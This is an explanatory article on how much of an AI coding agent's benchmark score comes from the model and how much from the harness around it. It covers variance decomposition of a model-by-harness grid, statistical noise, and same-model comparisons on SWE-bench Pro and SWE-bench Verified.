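# How much of an AI agent's benchmark score comes from the model and how much from the harness

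## What a harness does and why an agent score belongs to a pair

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands, reading files or browsing web pages. The model itself only takes in text and returns text. A second piece of software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), builds the model's input, carries out the actions its output requests, and ends the run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, uses the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. So is mini-SWE-agent, a research program of roughly 100 lines of Python.

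Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader. The grader examines what the agent leaves behind, so the score comes from the model and the harness together, yet leaderboards usually print it next to the model's name alone. Five benchmarks recur in the research on this problem:

- SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, which the agent resolves by editing the repository. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that span several files.
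- Terminal-Bench consists of difficult tasks in a command-line environment.
- GAIA poses questions for a general assistant, most of which take web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning.
- Tau-bench simulates customer service: the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.
- CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data.

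"Harness" can also mean the software that tests an agent. The SWE-bench "evaluation harness" runs a finished agent on the tasks and grades the result. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish the two terms by saying that an evaluation harness wraps an agent, while an agent harness wraps a model.

### One coding task, step by step

In a made-up task like those in SWE-bench, a Python date library has an open issue about its parser crashing on an empty string. The agent has to find the faulty function and fix it without breaking the rest of the library.

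The harness decides what the model reads first. The opening prompt contains the issue, some instructions and a list of tools with their descriptions, and it may contain more. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) surveys the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, Aider, ranks the repository's files by how central they are in its dependency graph and gives the model a map based on that ranking. Eight of the 13 leave the model to search for itself with general-purpose tools such as grep.

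Suppose the model replies with a request to search for the parser. The harness has to recognise that request in the model's output. Some models emit tool calls in a structured format that their provider defines, while others write them as JSON inside ordinary text, and the harness has to extract them. Two harnesses can handle the same call differently because of a stray comma. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a strict parser records a failed call where a permissive one recovers the call and continues.

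Next, the model edits the file. In some harnesses it gives an exact string and its replacement; in others it supplies a whole rewritten file or a list of changed lines. If the model gets one space wrong and the string to be replaced isn't in the file, one harness returns the raw error and another returns a structured message that identifies the problem. Agentless, another system in Rombaut's sample, has a mode that returns the same success message whatever edit the model submits and applies the edits afterwards.

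By now the history holds search results, file contents and test output, and it keeps growing. The model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Before the history outgrows that window, the harness has to drop, truncate or summarise parts of it, and may lose the error trace that showed where the bug was.

A harness also determines what happens when a tool fails, such as when a test command times out. For an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built three harnesses that differ in details like this. The simplest one does not retry after a tool failure. The middle one makes up to three attempts, with growing pauses between them, and feeds a recoverable error back to the model as an observation.

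When the model finally declares the bug fixed, the simplest harness accepts its patch, even an empty one. The most complete harness validates the output first, and it can return the run to an earlier checkpoint when it detects a loop of repeated actions. All three harnesses have a budget of 50 steps. On tasks that the simplest harness failed and the middle one solved, the logs show that the failed run often reached a plausible fix but then used up its steps, lost relevant information in the long history, or broke tests that had passed before. The benchmark's grader only runs its tests on the final patch and records a pass or a fail.

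### The loop in symbols

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, compress all these decisions into three procedures. A harness h is a triple (C, U, T): a context builder C, an executor U and a stopping rule T. The task x supplies a starting state s₀. The state sₜ at step t holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, three operations repeat:

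- cₜ = C(sₜ). The context builder turns the state into the context cₜ, which is everything the model receives at this step.
- aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ). The model m produces an action aₜ. The symbol πₘ stands for the model's response distribution, the probability of each possible output given that context; the dot is a placeholder for the output, and the tilde means "drawn at random from".
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x). The executor carries out the action in the task's environment, collects the observation oₜ (test output, say, or an error message) and updates the state to sₜ₊₁.

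The run ends when T signals a stop. The trajectory τ is the complete record of the run, and the task's grading function Rₓ turns it into a score Y = Rₓ(τ) between 0 and 1.

The model appears only in the second line, but its actions affect every later state, and the harness shapes every context the model acts on. After the first step, every part of the trajectory depends on both, so a researcher cannot isolate the model's contribution from a single run. Separating the two contributions requires changing one, keeping the other fixed and comparing the results.

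Zhang and colleagues use a nearly identical formalism to draw a stronger conclusion, that adaptation and error recovery are properties of the harness and not of the model. They reason that the model has no access to the state itself and no memory between steps beyond what the harness puts back into the context. Their conclusion seems too strong, because an error message in the context only helps if the model then draws a sensible next action from πₘ, and models can differ in how often they do. Zhang and colleagues also grant that things go wrong less often with a more capable model. The loop shows that both the model and the harness matter, but not how much each contributes.

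### How far real harnesses differ

Rombaut compared one fixed version of each of the 13 systems on 12 design dimensions. The number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 to 37. Aider has none because the user picks the files and the model only writes edits as text. Moatless Tools has 37, of which about 15 are active in a typical session. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because every system that lets the model choose its own actions supports reading, searching, editing and executing, and mini-SWE-agent does all four with a single shell tool.

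The control loops diverge more. Seven of the 13 systems use a plain cycle of thought, action and observation. Agentless has no such cycle: it runs a fixed pipeline of ten stages, generates 20 candidate patches by default and picks one by majority vote. Moatless Tools can run a tree search of the kind familiar from game-playing programs, with a numerical reward for each branch. For long histories Rombaut found seven strategies:

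| Way of shortening the history | Systems | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | mini-SWE-agent | The history grows until the run crashes |
| Truncation by rule | SWE-agent, DARS-Agent | SWE-agent keeps the first and the most recent observations and omits the rest |
| Structural limits | Prometheus, AutoCodeRover | Separate histories for separate stages, or caps on search rounds and results |
| Selection by token budget | Moatless Tools | The most recent material goes in first, until the budget is full |
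| Automatic summary | Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode | A model summarises older material once the history passes a threshold |
| Summary with a check | Gemini CLI | A further model call looks for lost information |
| Summary on request | Cline | The model itself can call for a summary |

The range among commercial products is even wider. Rombaut left out Claude Code because its source code was unpublished, but Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in a circulated snapshot of the code.

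Neither survey ran a benchmark, so neither shows that any of these differences changes a score, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's published SWE-bench Verified scores are close to those of harnesses with about a thousand times as much code, although the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Much of the code in a large harness handles permissions, recovery, cost control and extensions, which a benchmark may hardly use.

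### Where the model ends and the harness begins

The formula clearly separates πₘ from the harness, but in practice several settings could be counted as part of either, and studies do not all classify them the same way.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the widest definition of a harness, which includes sampling parameters, the rules for routing work between models and even the choice of the underlying model. This definition makes sense for an engineer optimising a whole system, but it can't be used to divide a score between model and harness because it treats the model as a harness setting. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition. When they swap harnesses, they keep the model's weights, the serving software, the context window and the deadline the same. They count everything else that ships with a harness as part of it: prompts, tool formats, retry and stopping rules,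 output limits and sampling settings.

**Reasoning effort** is the setting that controls how much a model deliberates before it answers. Zhang and colleagues ran each model at its provider's default settings in all three harnesses, and did not say whether reasoning effort belongs to the model or the harness. Zhu and colleagues place inference configuration in general outside the model and say an evaluator should standardise it. Leaderboard entries such as "GPT-5 Medium" instead treat effort as part of the model. This convention makes it easier to divide a score between model and harness, because effort changes πₘ but not C, U or T. It works only if the researcher prevents each harness from setting its own effort level.

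Token and time budgets are best treated as a condition of the test. Wang and colleagues gave every run one hour, and Zhang and colleagues gave every run 50 steps with 120 seconds per step. However, Zhang and colleagues list such limits among the harness details that a benchmark submission should disclose, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts budget control as part of harness engineering. An equal budget can still affect harnesses differently. In Wang and colleagues' study, with the same model on clinical calculations, one harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs, while two others usually produced an answer that the grader could score.

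The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the task, should be divided between the benchmark and the harness. Zhu and colleagues assign the content that defines the task, such as the role of a customer-service agent, to the benchmark, and the added procedure (how to plan, when to replan, worked examples) to the harness. The amount of added procedure varies widely. They compare a prompt of about 200 words from a function-calling benchmark, which only specifies an output format, with one of about 2,000 words from smolagents, a general-purpose agent library.

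Most authors treat retries as part of the harness, but the word covers two different practices. One is repeating a command after a network error, which takes few resources and gives the model no new information about the task. The other is restarting the whole task and keeping the best of several attempts. Rombaut observes that a system with mediocre individual patches could outscore a better one this way by sampling 40 of them. He recommends that benchmarks report single-attempt and multi-attempt results separately.

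Helper calls are the hardest case. Many harnesses call a model a second time to summarise the history or check an action. In the notation above, these calls belong to U, although a model does the work. Wang and colleagues limited the problem by using the same model for every helper call and counting the tokens toward the run's budget. Products do not follow that rule. Rombaut found four different models in Codex CLI, including one that rates the risk of tool calls, and SWE-agent can switch to another model when it retries a task. When a leaderboard lists such a system's score under one model's name, the score comes partly from models it does not list.

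### Three readings of one score

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways people read an agent score. Someone comparing models across papers takes it as a measure of the model's ability. Someone following the field takes a rising top score as progress on the benchmark. A company choosing what to deploy takes it as the quality of a complete system. They argue that only the last reading is currently well defined, because the company would deploy the same model and harness that produced the score.

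The other two need an extra assumption. A ranking of models assumes that their order would stay the same with another reasonable harness. A claim that models have improved over a year assumes that the harnesses did not also improve, or that someone has subtracted the harnesses' share of the gain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats an unusually good fit between a model and a harness as signal for a buyer who will use the two together, but as error for a researcher who wants to rank models independently of harnesses.

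Testing the assumption means answering three empirical questions. How much of the variation in scores comes from the model, how much from the harness, and how much from the particular combination? Does the best harness depend on the model inside it? And when a comparison uses one harness for every model, does that harness favour one of them? Zhu and colleagues raise the last concern about products such as Claude Code and Codex, which their makers optimise for their own models. If a competitor's model is run in such a harness, its score partly reflects how well it works with a design meant for another model.

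## How a score is divided into model, harness and interaction

Swapping the harness around one model shows only how that swap affects that model's score. The most complete alternative is a crossed (or factorial) design, in which researchers run every chosen model in every chosen harness on the same tasks. Each model-harness pairing is called a cell, and ideally each cell gets at least two runs, because an agent rarely scores exactly the same twice. Analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard method for grids like this, then splits the differences between scores into parts that add up to the total.

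### The decomposition

Wang and colleagues write the method out for agents. Let yₘₕᵣ be the score of model m in harness h on run r, averaged over the tasks. Then

yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

- μ is the grand mean, the average of every score in the grid.
- αₘ is the main effect of the model: its average over all harnesses and runs, minus μ.
- βₕ is the main effect of the harness: its average over all models and runs, minus μ.
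- γₘₕ is the interaction: the cell's average minus (μ + αₘ + βₕ). It is positive when the pair does better than the two main effects predict.
- εₘₕᵣ is the run deviation, the distance of one run from its cell's average.

Each term is what remains after subtracting the earlier terms, so the equation always holds exactly, regardless of how models or harnesses work. The model effects sum to zero, as do the harness effects, and the interactions sum to zero in every row and column of the grid.

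To measure how large each part is, one squares its values and adds them up over all runs. This gives a sum of squares (SS) for each part, and if every cell has the same number of runs, then

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

where SS(total) adds up the squared distances of all scores from μ. The cross products cancel because of the zero sums. Dividing each part by SS(total) gives its variance share, which statisticians also call eta-squared.

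A variance share describes the differences between scores, not the scores themselves. If every cell scored 60%, there would be no variation to divide, even though every agent needed both a model and a harness to score at all. Squaring also exaggerates large effects, so an effect twice as big in percentage points contributes four times as much to the sum of squares.

### Harness variance and model variance

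Zhang and colleagues use a second pair of measures. The harness variance HV(m) is the variance of model m's scores across the harnesses, and the model variance MV(h) is the variance of the models' scores within harness h. They average HV over the models and MV over the harnesses. The ratio of these averages, HV/MV, is meant to show whether changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model does.

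Both averages contain the interaction. As one model moves through the harnesses, its scores depart from its own average for two reasons: some harnesses are better in general (βₕ), and some suit this model unusually well or badly (γₘₕ). HV(m) is therefore the average of (βₕ + γₘₕ)² over the harnesses. Averaged over the models as well, this becomes the mean of βₕ² plus the mean of γₘₕ². The cross term disappears because, for any one harness, the interactions of all the models sum to zero. The same argument works for MV with models and harnesses exchanged. With N as the total number of runs, Wang and colleagues prove that

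mean HV = [SS(harness) + SS(interaction)] / N

mean MV = [SS(model) + SS(interaction)] / N

Subtracting mean MV from mean HV cancels the interaction, so mean HV is larger exactly when the harness main effect has a larger sum of squares than the model main effect. Their ratio doesn't show how large the interaction is, and a large interaction moves the ratio towards 1 whatever the main effects are.

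### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in each of the three harnesses described earlier, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose the tasks at random while keeping the benchmark's mix of difficulty, so 91 of the 100 are labelled with an estimated fix time of under an hour. They ran each combination of model and harness twice, and all the runs together cost about $216 in model fees.

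They chose the three models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard in April 2026 (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), but built the harnesses to differ widely. The minimal harness lists every tool with a long description and appends every step to the history. The improved one shows only the relevant tools, summarises older steps and retrieves up to five that look relevant. The full one also has the model check its work at each step and monitors for drift from the task.

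The table gives each cell's average over its two runs, with the interaction in brackets. HV and MV are in squared percentage points.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average | HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 (−0.7) | 56.5 (−1.6) | 65.5 (+2.3) | 58.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 (+0.9) | 58.5 (−0.4) | 63.5 (−0.6) | 59.0 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 (−0.2) | 59.0 (+1.9) | 60.5 (−1.7) | 57.2 | 13.7 |
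| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 | |
| MV | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | | |

For example, GPT-5.4's score of 55.0 in the minimal harness is the sum of a grand mean of 58.11, a model effect of +0.89, a harness effect of −4.94 and an interaction of +0.94.

The three model effects are +0.06, +0.89 and −0.94. Their squares add up to 1.69, and since each applies in three cells, SS(model) is 5.1. The harness effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06, which gives SS(harness) = 150.1. The nine squared interactions add up to 16.3. Out of a total of 171.4, the model accounts for 2.9%, the harness for 87.6% and the interaction for 9.5%. (These figures use the two-run averages, so the run deviations drop out. Counting all 18 runs separately puts 0.9% of the variation between runs and hardly changes the rest.)

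Dividing by the nine cells gives a mean HV of 18.5 and a mean MV of 2.4, which reproduces the ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues report. They also report that changing the harness moved GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 each, while changing the model within a harness moved scores by at most 5 points. They found ranking reversals, in which two models change order when the harness changes, in six of the nine combinations of a model pair with a harness pair.

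About three quarters of the mean MV in this grid is interaction. With main effects alone, the ratio of HV to MV is nearly 30 instead of 7.8. The paper's labels can be confusing because HV and MV refer only to the main effects in its formula for total variance but include the interaction in its definitions and table.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

The grid is the central evidence for what Zhang and colleagues call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They claim that for agents using comparable frontier models on long-horizon tasks, "HV is often comparable to or larger than MV", and that HV may dominate MV in many current evaluations. They conclude that when a benchmark reports scores from a single undisclosed harness, HV cannot be measured and the model comparisons are incomplete.

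Their theoretical reason is that the harness acts like the controller in a feedback system. It governs three quantities which, they argue, no change of model can fix:

- Stability: the expected distance between the agent's state and the goal does not grow from one step to the next.
- Context drift: how far the contents of the context window have moved from what they were at the start of the task.
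- Control lag: how many steps pass between the harness detecting a fault and a corrective signal reaching the model.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in the experiment, although the three harnesses differ on them by design. The better-equipped harnesses scored higher in the grid, but each step up from one harness to the next changed many components at once, so the results can't show that stability, drift or lag was the reason.

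The thesis applies only to long-horizon tasks and comparable models. Long-horizon tasks are those that need several steps of tool use, error recovery and context management. Models count as comparable unless their abilities are so far apart that MV "mechanically dominates" whatever the harness. The comparability condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because any grid in which the models differ a lot can be ruled out of scope. Zhang and colleagues concede part of this problem, acknowledging that their notion of comparability is informal and relies on leaderboard scores that themselves depend on harnesses.

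According to the paper, a result that would count against its thesis is a crossed experiment on long-horizon tasks, with comparable models, in which mean MV exceeds mean HV. This is a real test, but it doesn't quite match the claim. A single contrary experiment cannot refute a statement about what is "often" true. The paper also restates the thesis as a claim that the harness and the interaction together outweigh the model, which is easier to satisfy. Suppose the shares were 45% model, 30% harness and 25% interaction. The harness and interaction would together outweigh the model by 55 to 45, but MV would exceed HV by 70 to 55, because each includes the interaction. The same results would then support the restated thesis while meeting the paper's condition for falsifying it.

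In their medical study, Wang and colleagues found that MV was higher than HV on all four kinds of task. However, they tested five open-weight models, which hardly count as the comparable frontier models that the thesis is about.

### The shares depend on what is in the grid

A variance share is meaningful only relative to the models and harnesses in the grid. Suppose we add a fourth model that scores exactly 20 points below each harness's average (33.2, 38.0 and 43.2). The original nine scores are unchanged, and the harnesses still differ from each other by the same 5 points or so. But SS(model) rises from 5 to 905, and the model's share goes from 3% to 81%.

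| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 |
| With an imaginary model 20 points lower | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Without the minimal harness | 4% | 71% | 25% | 3.3 |

Adding a model that scores only about 9 points below the average would be enough to make the main effects of model and harness equal.

The last row of the table shows that the choice of harnesses also matters. Without the minimal harness, the ratio drops by more than half and the interaction makes up a quarter of the variation. A small part of the drop comes from the formula, which divides by the number of harnesses. Dividing by one less than that number, as is usual for samples, makes the ratio fall to 4.5. Few companies would deploy an agent that neither retries a failed tool nor rejects an empty patch, which may justify leaving out the minimal harness. But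 mini-SWE-agent's published scores suggest that a sparse harness is not necessarily weak.

The same thing happens with real models. On the record-retrieval tasks of the medical study, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.45 with three models and 0.64 after adding two more.

Given these choices, a ratio well above 1 was close to guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues picked models within a point of each other on a leaderboard, which makes the denominator small, and built harnesses ranging from bare to fully equipped, which makes the numerator large. This is a fair way to answer the narrow question of whether the harness can matter more than the model to a buyer choosing among models at the top of a leaderboard. For these three models and three harnesses, it did. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal, and they list the lack of an agreed measure of distance between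 harnesses as an open problem. Without such a measure, the variance due to harnesses depends on which ones the experimenter chose.

### Whether the reversals exceed the noise

The six reversals matter more than the ratio for anyone comparing models, because they imply that the models' ranking depends on the harness. GPT-5.4 leads in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. But the reversals rest on small gaps. In three of the six, one of the two gaps is only half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

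In the first run, Kimi K2.6 tied with GPT-5.4 in the improved harness and with GLM-5.1 in the minimal one. Not counting ties, the first run has three reversals in order and the second has six.

Six reversals out of nine is also less impressive than it sounds. With three harnesses, two models can change order in at most two of the three harness pairs, so the three model pairs can produce at most six reversals. If three equally good models finished in a random order in each harness, six reversals would appear 47% of the time.

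The remaining three reversals involve gaps of 2 to 5 points, much larger than the variation between repeated runs in this experiment. Three of the nine cells had identical scores in both runs, and the other six differed by a single task, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 points per run.

Other measurements make such close agreement surprising. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses, ten times each at two sampling settings, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even at a sampling temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic. A run of 100 tasks is noisier than a run of 500 by a factor of about √5, so the equivalent standard deviation for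 Zhang and colleagues' grid would be 1.6 to 4.0 points. Newer models may be more consistent, and the strongest model in the paper solved a steadier set of tasks than a weaker one. But at its recommended setting in one harness, that model averaged 63.5%, similar to the better cells here, and its standard deviation scales to about 2.5 points, so a 2-point gap between two cells would not be unusual.

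There is a further source of uncertainty, which repeating the same tasks cannot reveal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study unrelated to the medical one, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not other, equally good ones. From comparisons of many pairs of models on the same questions, he derives a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, covering both kinds of noise:

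SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the share of tasks solved and N here is the number of tasks. For 58% on 100 tasks, this gives 4.9 points for single runs. Averaging two runs reduces only the prediction noise, so the figure for this grid lies somewhere between 3.5 and 4.9. The largest gap between two models in any one harness is 5 points, and most are under 3.5. On a different hundred tasks, the order of the models could easily be different again, even with the harness unchanged.

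The experiment gives good evidence that these harnesses differ but weak evidence that they reorder these models. The step from the minimal to the full harness raised the average score by 10 points, and all three models improved at both steps. The ratio of HV to MV was also similar in the two runs, at 8.7 and 6.8.

Noise also affects the ratio. If three identical models each had two runs with the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, chance alone would produce an average MV of roughly 0.8 to 5.4, a range that includes the published value of 2.4. When experimenters deliberately choose closely matched models, the denominator may contain little besides interaction and noise, which would make the ratio hard to interpret.

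### Harnesses that exist and harnesses in general

A grid can answer two kinds of question. A company deciding between three particular harnesses wants to know how far those three differ. A researcher who writes that "the harness matters more than the model" is talking about harnesses in general, including ones outside the experiment. Statisticians call these the fixed-effects and the random-effects view. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes the distinction as one between inferences about the existing levels of a factor and inferences about new levels. (A level is one of the options the experiment includes: here, one harness.)

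The difference matters a lot in practice when a factor has few levels. Gelman gives the extreme case of a factor with two levels and plenty of data on both. Researchers can then learn a lot about those two levels but almost nothing about others from the same group, because they have to estimate the group's spread from the one difference between them.

Three harnesses are also too few to estimate the variance across harnesses reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the three harnesses were random draws from a normally distributed population, a 95% interval for that population's standard deviation would run from about 2.6 to 31 points, even ignoring all noise in the scores. But each harness was built by adding to the one before, so they were not random draws, and no calculation on this grid can give the variance across harnesses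 in general.

The thesis nevertheless needs this quantity. Zhang and colleagues define HV as a variance over harnesses drawn from a distribution P(H), a random-effects definition, but they compute it from three chosen harnesses, a fixed-effects calculation. They acknowledge the difference elsewhere in the paper and advise researchers who sample harnesses from a larger population to estimate the interaction with a mixed-effects model. Reliability coefficients, which estimate how well a ranking of models would hold on other harnesses, also depend on treating harnesses as random effects.

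In small grids, variance shares also come out too high for effects that are small or absent. The averages in a grid contain noise, so even identical models will have slightly different averages. Squaring makes every deviation positive, so the noise adds up instead of cancelling out. Gelman states the general rule that the expected variance between estimated effects equals the variance between the true effects plus the variance of estimation.

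*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer on ANOVA, gives a less biased alternative called omega-squared:

ω² = df × (MS(effect) − MS(error)) / (SS(total) + MS(error))

Here df is the number of degrees of freedom, which for the interaction in a three-by-three grid is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. MS, the mean square, is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. MS(error) comes from the differences between repeated runs, so you can't calculate it from a grid with one run per cell. For the 18 runs of Zhang and colleagues, the correction lowers the interaction's share only from 9.4% to 9.0%.

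The correction is small because the repeated runs gave similar scores. If the standard deviation between runs had been about 2.9 points, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues' measurements suggest for 100 tasks, noise alone would be expected to produce an interaction as large as the one in the table.

Besides a disclosure form called the Harness Card, Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report partial eta-squared, which is SS(interaction) divided by SS(interaction) + SS(runs). The formula leaves out the main effects of model and harness, so the result can mislead readers who take it for a share of the total variation. For the paper's own runs it is 0.92, although the interaction accounts for only about 9% of all variation. Zhang and colleagues warn that the statistic is biased upwards in small grids and that a large value is neither necessary nor sufficient for models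 to change order. They therefore ask evaluators to report a count of reversals as well, along with either omega-squared or a bootstrap interval.

### Percentage points and log-odds

An interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. Benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which can't go below 0 or above 100. Scores can also be expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion solved. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and the same difference in percentage points is larger in log-odds near 0% or 100%. For example, going from 1% to 2% is a much larger step in log-odds than going from 50% to 51%.

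Suppose a better harness triples the odds of success for every model. A model that solved half the tasks goes from 50% to 75%, a weak model from 5% to about 14%, and a very strong one from 95% to about 98%. The gains are about 25, 9 and 3 percentage points, so the harness appears to suit the middle model best. But all three gains are equal in log-odds, so on that scale the model and harness don't interact.

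The reverse can also happen. If a harness adds 4 points to every model's score, there is no interaction in percentage points, but there is one in the odds. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five, while going from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2. Researchers in other fields have long known about this problem. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates it with memory experiments in which the effects of two conditions on memory strength add up, but the conditions appear to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall instead.

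The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more tasks an agent will complete. Log-odds are better for asking whether a harness gives a weak and a strong model the same relative help, since a model at 95% has only 5 points left to gain. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* addresses a similar problem with bounded measurements. It recommends log-odds by default, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain.

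Using log-odds instead of percentages makes almost no difference for the three-by-three grid, because all nine scores lie between 52% and 65.5%, where log-odds rise almost in a straight line with the percentage. In log-odds, the model's share is 3%, the harness's is 87% and the interaction's is 10%. The choice of scale matters much more on very hard benchmarks, where most scores are near zero, and on nearly solved ones.

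The choice of scale matters less when the ranking of two models reverses. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* describes a result from measurement theory showing that a change of scale that preserves order can remove an interaction if the lines on a graph do not cross, but not if they do. If GLM-5.1 really scores below GPT-5.4 in one harness and above it in another, the same is true when the scores are converted to log-odds.

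## The same model in different harnesses on SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro

The simplest evidence of a harness effect comes from running one model in two harnesses. In an early case from 2024, SWE-agent gave a language model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files, and the model solved more SWE-bench tasks than it did with an ordinary Linux shell. Mini-SWE-agent, a later and much smaller program, gives the model only the shell. The benchmark's own team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and SWE-bench (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored level with Claude Sonnet 4 in it. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this comparison is fair because every model gets the same prompt, but that it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

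### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Several organisations have run Claude Opus 4.5 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, used SWE-agent and publishes the result on its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports runs in the commercial products Claude Code, Cursor and Auggie. Joobandi works for Augment Code, which sells Auggie. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, used Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists its results next to the score Anthropic reported. Zhang and colleagues report the highest figure, which they credit to Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents.

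| Harness | Who ran it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's setup | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Unclear; credited to Morph | 55.4% |

Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead over the other two products to its index of the whole codebase, which can find relevant code that a text search misses. The evidence for this is weak. Auggie leads Cursor by 1.6 points and Claude Code by 2.1, and the standard error of such a gap on 731 tasks is about 1.8 points by Wang's rule of thumb. (Joobandi says Auggie solved 15 and 17 more tasks, but the percentages imply about 12 and 15.) Terminus-2 has no index and came within half a point of Auggie.

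SWE-agent scored 5.5 points below Terminus-2 and 5.9 below Auggie. These gaps are about three standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. SWE-agent may suit this model badly, but Scale may also have used less generous settings than the other two organisations.

The 55.4% deserves little weight until someone publishes the run behind it. Augment Code's run of the same model in the same product scored almost 6 points lower. Morph is also an unreliable source for other people's results. Its *Augment Code vs Claude Code in 2026* gives Auggie the same 51.8% as Joobandi does, but gives different scores for Cursor (about 46%) and Claude Code (about 34.8%).

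### GPT models in Terminus-2 and Codex

CAIS also ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex to check its setup against the scores OpenAI reported. These comparisons are better than the ones for Opus 4.5 because a single evaluator ran both harnesses on the same tasks. All three models used their highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference | Reported by OpenAI |
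|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 52.4% |

The two smaller models gain far more from Codex than the full model does. The full model leads nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. CAIS reports a larger gap, of 25 points, for the older GPT-5.

Codex is the native harness for these models, so the gains may not carry over to models from other developers. A bare command line also doesn't put every model at a disadvantage. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* shows smaller gains from native harnesses on a different benchmark, made up of questions about codebases. GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points higher in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in Claude Code.

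Morph summarises a test of newer models that a team at imec, a Belgian research institute, published in September 2026. The team ran two open-weight models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks respectively, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32. With so few tasks, the standard error of a difference is about four tasks, so the results don't show that any of these harnesses is more accurate than another. Cost differed more clearly, with GLM-5.3-Flash using $22.80 of computing time in Codex and $45 in each of the other two.

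### Comparisons on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The chart behind these figures shows scores from about 55% to 72% across three harnesses, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential choice in the setup of such a test, especially for weaker models.

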